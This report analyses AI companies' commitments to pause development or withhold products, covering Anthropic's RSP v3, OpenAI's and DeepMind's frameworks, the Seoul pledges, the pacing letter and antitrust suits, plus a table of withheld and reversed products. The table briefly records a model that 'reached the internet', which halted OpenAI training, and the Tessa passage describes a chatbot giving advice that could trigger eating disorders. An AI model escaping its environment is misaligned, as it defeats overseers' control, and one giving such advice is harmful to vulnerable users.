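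Anthropic dropped its general duty to pause in February 2026. Explaining the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0*, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were also ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

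Anthropic also complained that governments had acted slowly, and said it could not meet the strictest security requirements alone. It cited a RAND report describing protection against the most capable states as "currently not possible". The company could have defined its higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) mainly argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it planned to do regardless of others from what it thought the whole industry should do, and wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Firstpost reported that the company was blunter with Business Insider, citing "heightened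 competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

The argument about competitors is serious, because a pause by one company does little good if a more careless one takes its place. But every company in a race can make that argument, and Anthropic already knew about the race when it wrote the 2023 footnote. The difference now was that the higher levels were close enough for compliance to be expensive.

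Critics treated the revision as a broken promise. The post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on the forum LessWrong, conceded that people could easily have thought the policy bound Anthropic to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. One critic replied that employees had explicitly told him so more than a dozen times, and had said he should hold the company to it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that some outsiders now thought laboratories' safety commitments were worthless.

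In Anthropic's defence, it had always reserved the right to amend the policy, and it followed its own procedure when it did. But a company that can rewrite a commitment before it becomes hard to keep has promised only to announce the change. The announcement still has some value, since it gave critics and Anthropic's staff a chance to object.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, called the revision the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress:

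- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained before going ahead. The duty ends once it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it must match their safety measures.

Neither duty applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic also acknowledges that it will often not know which situation it is in.

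In exchange, Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead, but the board and the trust must also approve if the decision relies heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous. If a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, an outside reviewer must see a fuller version and comment publicly.

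In April Anthropic clarified on its policy updates page that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit (Anthropic, 2026). In November it delayed the release of its next frontier model by six weeks to strengthen protections against unauthorised hacking. Dario Amodei said the company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic can therefore hold a model back without a general duty to do so, but outsiders have no published threshold for judging whether six weeks is enough. Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

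### OpenAI keeps a promise and starts to rewrite it

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It graded models' risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, the ability to act autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI promised to release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and to develop it further only if that risk was high or lower. An internal Safety Advisory Group made recommendations, the company's leaders made the decisions, and the board could reverse them.

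In April 2025 OpenAI reduced the grades to High and Critical. A model rated High needed strong safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needed them during development. OpenAI would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified those safeguards. The company also removed persuasion from the framework, so no level of persuasive ability would trigger a stop, and said it would handle that risk through its usage rules and other policies.

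The same revision added a clause allowing OpenAI to relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed and announce the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. This is a smaller retreat than Anthropic's in 2026, because the duty to stop remains the default, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions.

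OpenAI applied the rule on Critical models in August 2026, but only to work on Astra that lacked stronger security. On 18 August it announced that it was rewriting the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. That is a good reason to revise it, but the announcement came less than two weeks after the rule on Critical models had first forced OpenAI to stop anything, and a company has a motive to soften a rule that has just held it back. OpenAI was still using the old ratings in November, when it released GPT-6.2 Astra.

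Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause and argued that pacing should mean giving a laboratory enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than imposing a fixed delay. Andrew Freedman of the safety non-profit Fathom told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for companies to check their models' alignment.

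A promise to pause also depends on who does the checking. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, shortly before the Astra tests. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained in place (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

OpenAI has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for meeting its legal obligations in California and the European Union. Under this framework, the company does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable unless it adds enough safeguards. The risks covered include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and allows fines of up to $1 million for a violation. It also lets a company change its framework, including any promise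 not to deploy a model, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, uses "critical capability levels" and early-warning tests. If a model triggered a warning before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or add measures such as more precise tests. From the beginning, the framework therefore included an alternative to pausing.

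In February 2025, the same month Google dropped its weapons pledge, Google DeepMind rewrote this passage to say that a response plan "may" include putting work on hold. It added that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Its reason, much like the one Anthropic gave a year later, was that some safeguards do society little good unless every company adopts them. In September 2025, DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangers it tests for, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own list.

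In its Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophic cyberattack or a chemical or biological attack, if the company could not reduce the risk. It also promised not to release a model that gave significant help towards such an attack without fully enabling it. The word "uniquely" means that Meta need not stop if attackers could do the same thing with somebody else's model. In its 2023 footnote, Anthropic had refused to make that comparison.

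### The Seoul commitments and the scorecards

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

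The Seoul commitments are the broadest written promise to stop, and on their face they bind the signatories. But the companies set their own thresholds and judge their own models, and there is no penalty for breaking the commitments. The commitments are also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's 2026 policy, which describes the safeguards the industry needs but doesn't guarantee that Anthropic will provide them alone. Whether the policy breaks the Seoul promise depends on whether Anthropic's recommendations to the industry count as its own thresholds.

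Two groups of researchers have scored the companies' promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang and colleagues examined 16 companies that had signed eight commitments to the Biden administration. The commitments covered subjects such as security and testing but did not include a promise to pause. The researchers wrote a detailed rubric and scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company may protect its weights well without describing how, so the scores reflect disclosure as much as conduct.

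*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) compared the frameworks that 12 companies had published after the Seoul summit with 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best existing practices from all 12 would have reached only 52%. One of the most common gaps was a failure to specify the capability thresholds at which development would pause. The study did not assess whether companies followed their frameworks, but outsiders can hardly check whether a company has kept a promise to pause if it never specified the threshold.

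Anthropic has also checked its own compliance. In 2024 it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and that it had not designed the tests in one area to provide the promised sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and responded partly by making the policy more flexible. Its current policy provides for a roughly annual outside review of whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were safe.

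### A letter asking for the means to slow down

If a company will not pause alone, several could pause together. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities would pause and notify the others, who would pause related work too. They would resume once they had put adequate precautions in place. The scheme could rely on public pressure, an agreement between companies, a shared auditor or a law.

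The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, published on 28 July 2026, was much less specific. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* counted 1,134 signatories from leading AI companies at the launch, including Dario Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark. Willison later gave the number as 1,324 and named OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as a signatory. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

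The letter does not oblige anyone to stop. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz noted with approval that it separates preparing for a slowdown from calling for one now, which made it easier to sign. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported that some signatories had doubts even about preparing. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Joshua Achiam, then at OpenAI, did not know what form the tools should take.

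### The antitrust problem

Competition law makes it riskier for companies to pause together than alone. US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that limit what they supply, and a joint pause could look like one, whatever its purpose.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so companies could discuss safety. Altman had said safety work need not wait for one.

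The lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to keep any joint commitment vague, even though its claims are unproven and public statements in favour of slowing down are a long way from a signed agreement. A waiver would remove some of that risk but would not oblige anyone to pause. In November the US Chamber of Commerce published *AI & Antitrust*, in which most of the antitrust experts who answered a question about a formal exemption opposed one, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.

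### Proposals for law, and the White House accord

In November, Amodei (2026) proposed a law to slow AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The law would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and outside evaluators working inside the companies. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people setting the pace. He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily and hoped to formalise them over time.

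OpenAI proposed its own industry-wide limits that month, and Mowshowitz (2026) discussed the two companies' plans together in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Neither plan can make a competitor stop unless that competitor agrees or a government enacts the plan.

The Trump administration chose self-regulation. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). They agreed to internal controls, independent audits, board oversight and protections against models gaining unintended access to computer systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project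 optimism and police yourselves." Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described the accord as a continuation of this approach.

In December the companies agreed to a timetable for the accord, which until then had no dates. By 31 December 2026 each is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

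None of these commitments requires a company to stop training or withhold a model, even if an auditor finds a serious fault. But credible published audits could help trigger Anthropic's remaining duty to match its competitors' safety measures, which applies only when it has strong evidence of what those measures are. The audits would have to cover every competitor with a highly capable model, including any that did not sign the accord.

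## What triggered the decisions and what reversed them

Because few of the companies that held products back had promised in writing to do so, the best evidence of their reasons is what happened just before and after each decision. The main cases stood as follows in early December 2026.

| What the company held back | Trigger | Cost to the company | Did rivals offer the same? | How long | How it ended |
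|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's pledge against AI weapons, 2018 | Staff protest | Military work it wanted | Yes | About 6½ years | Google removed the pledge |
| OpenAI's full GPT-2, 2019 | Fear of misuse, wish to set a norm | Little money | Not at first | 9 months | Full release |
| Google's chatbots, 2020 | Worries about safety and reputation | Its early lead | Not until ChatGPT | About 3 years | Release as Bard |
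| IBM's general-purpose facial recognition, 2020 | Protests (timing at least) | Little revenue | Yes | About 3 years | Partial reversal through a British contract |
| Amazon's face matching for police, 2020 | Protests | Little revenue | Yes | Nearly 6 years by May 2026 | Still in force then, with exceptions |
| Microsoft's facial recognition for US police, 2020 | Protests | No existing customers | Yes | Since 2020 | Extended in 2024 |
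| Meta's face tagging, 2021 | Legal costs, bad publicity | A feature of declining importance | In part | 3 years | Facial recognition returned for other uses |
| Facial recognition in Meta's glasses, 2021 | Expected criticism | Unknown | Only as a home-made system | Since 2021 | Still withheld, with no promise |
| Anthropic's first Claude, 2022 | Fear of starting a race | Perhaps billions of dollars | Not until ChatGPT | Over half a year | Release |
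| Face uploads to DALL-E 2, 2022 | Fear of misuse | Some customers | Not until Stable Diffusion | About 5 months | Allowed |
| Microsoft's and Meta's voice-cloning models, 2023 | Fear of misuse | Little | Yes | Since 2023 | Apparently never released |
| OpenAI's voice cloning, 2024 | Fear of misuse | Some sales | Yes | 21 months | Sale to selected businesses |
| Gemini's pictures of people, 2024 | Users' complaints | Small | Yes | 6 months | Return after repair |
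| Character.AI's open-ended chat for minors, 2025 | Lawsuits and regulators | About a tenth of its users | Yes | Since November 2025 | In force, company being sold |
| Claude for two military uses, 2026 | Pentagon demand for all lawful uses | Up to $200 million, possibly far more | Yes | Since February 2026 | Still refused |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Its hacking ability | Part of its possible revenue | In part | 9 weeks | Limited public version |
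| Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon, 2026 | Fear of hacking | 13 days of general sales each | In part | 13 days each | Release |
| OpenAI's frontier training, September 2026 | A model reached the internet | 11 days | Rivals carried on | 11 days | Resumed with new limits |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Poor results in safety tests | A planned launch | In part | Permanent so far | Successor after 50 days |

Companies that held something back before launch mostly acted on their own worries about misuse, safety or reputation. Once a product had customers, companies usually restricted or withdrew it after pressure from staff, protesters, users or courts.

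### What two wider studies found

Chappidi and Singh looked for abandoned systems in a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies. A search for words such as "suspension" and "withdrawal" produced 143 candidates, and they kept the 91 in which an organisation had abandoned an AI system, 77 of them after deployment. Many cases had several causes. Ethical concerns were a factor in 81 cases, of which about half involved discrimination and about half involved privacy or security. Feedback from users, experts, campaigners or the press was a factor in 48, legal concerns in 38 and development problems in 26, though the paper's summary table gives slightly lower numbers for these three.

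The researchers surveyed 28 people who work on AI systems, who gave quite different reasons. They described 12 abandoned projects and five more that they thought their organisations should have abandoned. Of these 17 projects, 14 had development problems, nine lacked resources and nine had organisational problems such as changing priorities. Only three raised ethical concerns. One organisation stopped building its own language model because it had too little data and computing power and could more easily buy one.

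The findings from the database and the survey are compatible. Incidents usually enter the database because somebody has complained about harm, so ethical concerns will almost always dominate there, while the survey also covered projects that ended before outsiders could object. Organisations may also prefer to give the less embarrassing reason. When Stanford University took down Alpaca, a language model that critics faulted for misinformation, the university's spokesperson cited only the cost of maintaining it.

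Neither source gives a reversal rate. Chappidi and Singh excluded systems that were later reinstated, so their 91 cases contain no known reversals. The 52 cases they excluded also include scams and other incidents that did not involve a real AI system, and they did not report how many were reinstatements. They called "resurrection" a likely outcome. Uber, for example, suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but continued in Pittsburgh. Some of their survey respondents expected their employers to revive a project once more time or staff became available.

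*The Fall of an Algorithm* covers the process rather than the reasons, and divides 40 campaigns into six stages: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. Tessa, a chatbot run by the US National Eating Disorders Association, went through several of these stages within days. In May 2023 an activist posted screenshots in which Tessa gave advice that could trigger an eating disorder. The association's vice-president for communications accused the activist of lying, then withdrew the accusation as other users objected. Two days after the post, the association announced it would shut Tessa down.

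"Death" covers what happens after the decision, including whether the owner compensates people and whether the software reappears. PredPol, which sold crime-prediction software, lost the Los Angeles police as a customer and renamed itself Geolitica a month later. Another company eventually bought some of its technology and kept versions of it in use.

The study names seven factors that affected whether and how fast an owner gave up a system:

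- whether it was a consumer product or something officials used on people who might not know about it
- what the owner wanted from it, and whether critics could challenge that aim
- how many other processes depended on it
- whether the public knew it existed
- whether outsiders could test it
- how visible the criticism was
- whether lawmakers were willing to act

Complaints that an owner settled in private were less likely to end a system than those that became public.

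These factors, especially visibility, fit the products withdrawn after launch. They explain much less about GPT-2 or Mythos Preview, because no campaign preceded those decisions.

### Why companies changed their minds

Rivals' releases caused the fastest large reversals. According to an internal Google memo seen by CNBC, the LaMDA team had to prioritize a response over other projects "as a result of ChatGPT". This evidence is unusually direct, because most companies credit better safeguards for their reversals. According to TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot*, ChatGPT would also take criticism that would otherwise have fallen on Google and teach people to distrust what chatbots told them. If so, ChatGPT reduced the risk to Google's reputation without making Google's own chatbot more accurate. Anthropic also released Claude after ChatGPT's launch, and Stable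 Diffusion probably led OpenAI to restore face uploads to DALL-E 2 sooner.

Other companies resumed when they judged that they had met a condition they had set themselves. OpenAI built the consent check it had called for before selling voice cloning, and Google fixed how Gemini generated pictures of people. GPT-2 is partly such a case, but OpenAI's plan in August 2019 was to release the full model within a few months unless a partner's findings or misuse of the smaller version changed its mind. In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and released the model, although copies had by then made the restriction nearly pointless. A lack of evidence favours release under this kind of rule, but it favours waiting if a company has promised to withhold a product until it has shown it to be safe.

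Politics mattered most in work for governments. Google cited world politics when it dropped its pledge on weapons, and it also had a commercial reason, because the military market was growing. OpenAI widened access to GPT-5.6 when the Trump administration lifted the limits it had asked for. Anthropic partly blamed slow governments when it dropped its general duty to pause, and none of the three reversals needed a new law.

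A company can bring a technology back for a new customer or use without openly changing its policy, as IBM did with its British contract, Meta with its checks on scam advertisements and Axon with its trial in Edmonton. Each company could argue that the new use differed from the one it had given up, or that circumstances had changed.

Quiet lapses are the hardest to find. The nearest known example is the facial recognition code that Meta shipped in its glasses app, though the company never switched the feature on. Amazon quietly narrowed its moratorium rather than letting it lapse, and did so earlier than the dispute over the FBI suggests. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* compared archived copies of Amazon's service terms. The copy from 24 June 2020, two weeks after the announcement, did not mention the moratorium, while the copy from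 26 June limited it to criminal investigations. Amazon's defence in 2024 therefore matched its 2020 terms, but not its broader public promise.

The terms published by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, still contained the moratorium in May 2026. They bar police departments from using face comparison in criminal investigations, except to find missing people. A separate clause sets rules for "law enforcement agencies" that use the same feature in criminal investigations, including a duty to train staff and disclose the use to the public. The terms define "law enforcement agency" but not "police department". Either the moratorium does not cover some investigators, or Amazon is keeping rules ready for when it ends. Biometric Update, a trade news site, also reported a British lawsuit in which a former employee alleged that Amazon had sold Rekognition to British police. Amazon denied breaking its promise.

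### Where the simple explanations fail

Companies seem to end their restraint when a competitor threatens their main business, as ChatGPT threatened Google's. A competitor selling the same product isn't always enough. Microsoft held back voice cloning and police facial recognition for years while smaller companies sold both freely. Competition also doesn't fully explain why Google reversed its pledge on weapons in 2025. Rivals had sold to the Pentagon throughout, and military contracts were never Google's main business, so the reversal needs a political explanation too.

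Perhaps companies keep promises when doing so costs them little. Amazon's refusal to sell police its own face matching fits this explanation, especially since it can still earn money when police run a partner's software on its cloud. According to Biometric Update, an AWS sales team has promoted other companies' products to American police, including number-plate tracking from Flock Safety and face tracking from Veritone.

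The theory misses that the cost of a promise can rise long after a company makes it. IBM's exit cost little in 2020, but three years later a large British contract was on offer. An estimate of the cost made on the day of the announcement is therefore a poor guide to whether the promise will last. Anthropic is the main exception in the other direction, because it has kept its two military limits despite severe government penalties, some of which a court suspended.

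Companies usually say they released a product because it had become safer. That explanation is convincing for Gemini's pictures, which returned after six months with new restrictions, and for OpenAI's voice cloning. It is not convincing for Bard, because Google lowered its fairness standard before the launch, or for the first Claude, which Anthropic released because of ChatGPT.

Staff pressure has an equally mixed record, since it ended Google's work on Maven but not its Israeli contract.

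### Which kinds of restraint lasted

Legal risk is most clearly linked to lasting restraint. When Meta brought back facial recognition in October 2024, it excluded Illinois and Texas, where it had agreed to large settlements, from its first tests. The company, the feature and the month were the same, so the law most likely explains the difference. Character.AI's restriction also followed lawsuits and was still in force a year later. Legal risk does not always prevent a return, though, since Meta resumed elsewhere and could add these states later.

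Restraint is also more likely to last while it costs the company little. Microsoft's police ban and the decisions to withhold voice-cloning models both cost little. Restraint was generally shorter where the product was central to the company's business. The restrictions on Gemini 4 lasted days and the one on Mythos Preview lasted weeks, but the refusals to sell facial recognition to police have lasted years.

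Who decides when a company has met a condition matters more than how clear the condition is. OpenAI and Google could build their own safeguards and declare them sufficient, so their conditions led to orderly releases. Microsoft tied its promise to a national law, which it could lobby for but not pass. *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (Kimery, 2026) described a new attempt in September 2026 to make federal agencies get explicit approval from Congress for biometric systems. Congress was still debating basic limits more than six years after Microsoft made its promise.

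Amazon had also waited for Congress, though Associated Press reported that the company gave no reason when it extended its pause in 2021. AI Business (2021) noted that neither of two bills then before Congress would have stopped police from using Rekognition if Amazon sold it to them. So a company that promises to wait for "regulation" may be free to end its pause under a law that barely restricts its product.

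Outside scrutiny works best against hidden breaches. Meta removed the code from its glasses app a day after WIRED exposed it, and Microsoft cut off an Israeli military unit after journalists reported what its own earlier reviews had missed. But publicity has done little to stop companies that change their policies openly. Google deleted its weapons pledge and Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and neither restored the old wording despite criticism.

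These cases suggest that companies hold back longer when other suppliers already offer the product. Most of the long refusals were in such markets, while Google and Anthropic, which had chatbots the public could not get elsewhere, gave up waiting within months of ChatGPT's launch. A company that withholds a valuable product nobody else has gives up a lead it can lose at any moment, whereas one that stays out of a crowded market gives up only a share of existing business. Waiting protects people most when nobody else can supply the product, so many of the longest-lasting decisions kept relatively little from people determined to get the technology. There are exceptions, such as Meta's refusal to publish Voicebox.

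### Why the cases give no odds

The share of reversals in the table is not a reliable estimate of the chance that a company will go back on its word. The cases are there because they left good evidence, and a reversal often creates that evidence. Suppose companies hold back 100 products and later release 20 of them. If 15 of the releases make the news, but only five of the 80 lasting refusals do, then 15 of the 20 public cases will be reversals, a rate of 75% when the true rate is 20%. The table could also understate reversals, because a company that lets a promise lapse has good reason not to announce it.

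Many decisions are also too recent to classify. Anthropic has kept its military limits through their first serious test, but that test began less than a year ago. Google's pledge on weapons would have counted as lasting restraint until the company dropped it in February 2025.

The cases are also not independent. The same protests prompted three of the facial recognition decisions, and the launch of ChatGPT helped end the delays at both Google and Anthropic. Most of the examples come from a few companies, so one management's habits can look like a general rule. The total also depends on how partial reversals such as IBM's are classified. For the same reasons, the features that go with lasting restraint are only clues to its causes. Microsoft's police ban, for instance, combined low cost, a condition outside the company's control and many other suppliers, and no comparison within this group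 can separate the effects of the three factors.

The 91 abandoned systems in the incident database make up about 4% of its entries, but this can't be taken as the rate for all AI products, because the database covers controversies and most products never appear in it. To estimate a real rate, researchers would need to list decisions as companies made them, including private ones, and follow every case for the same number of years.
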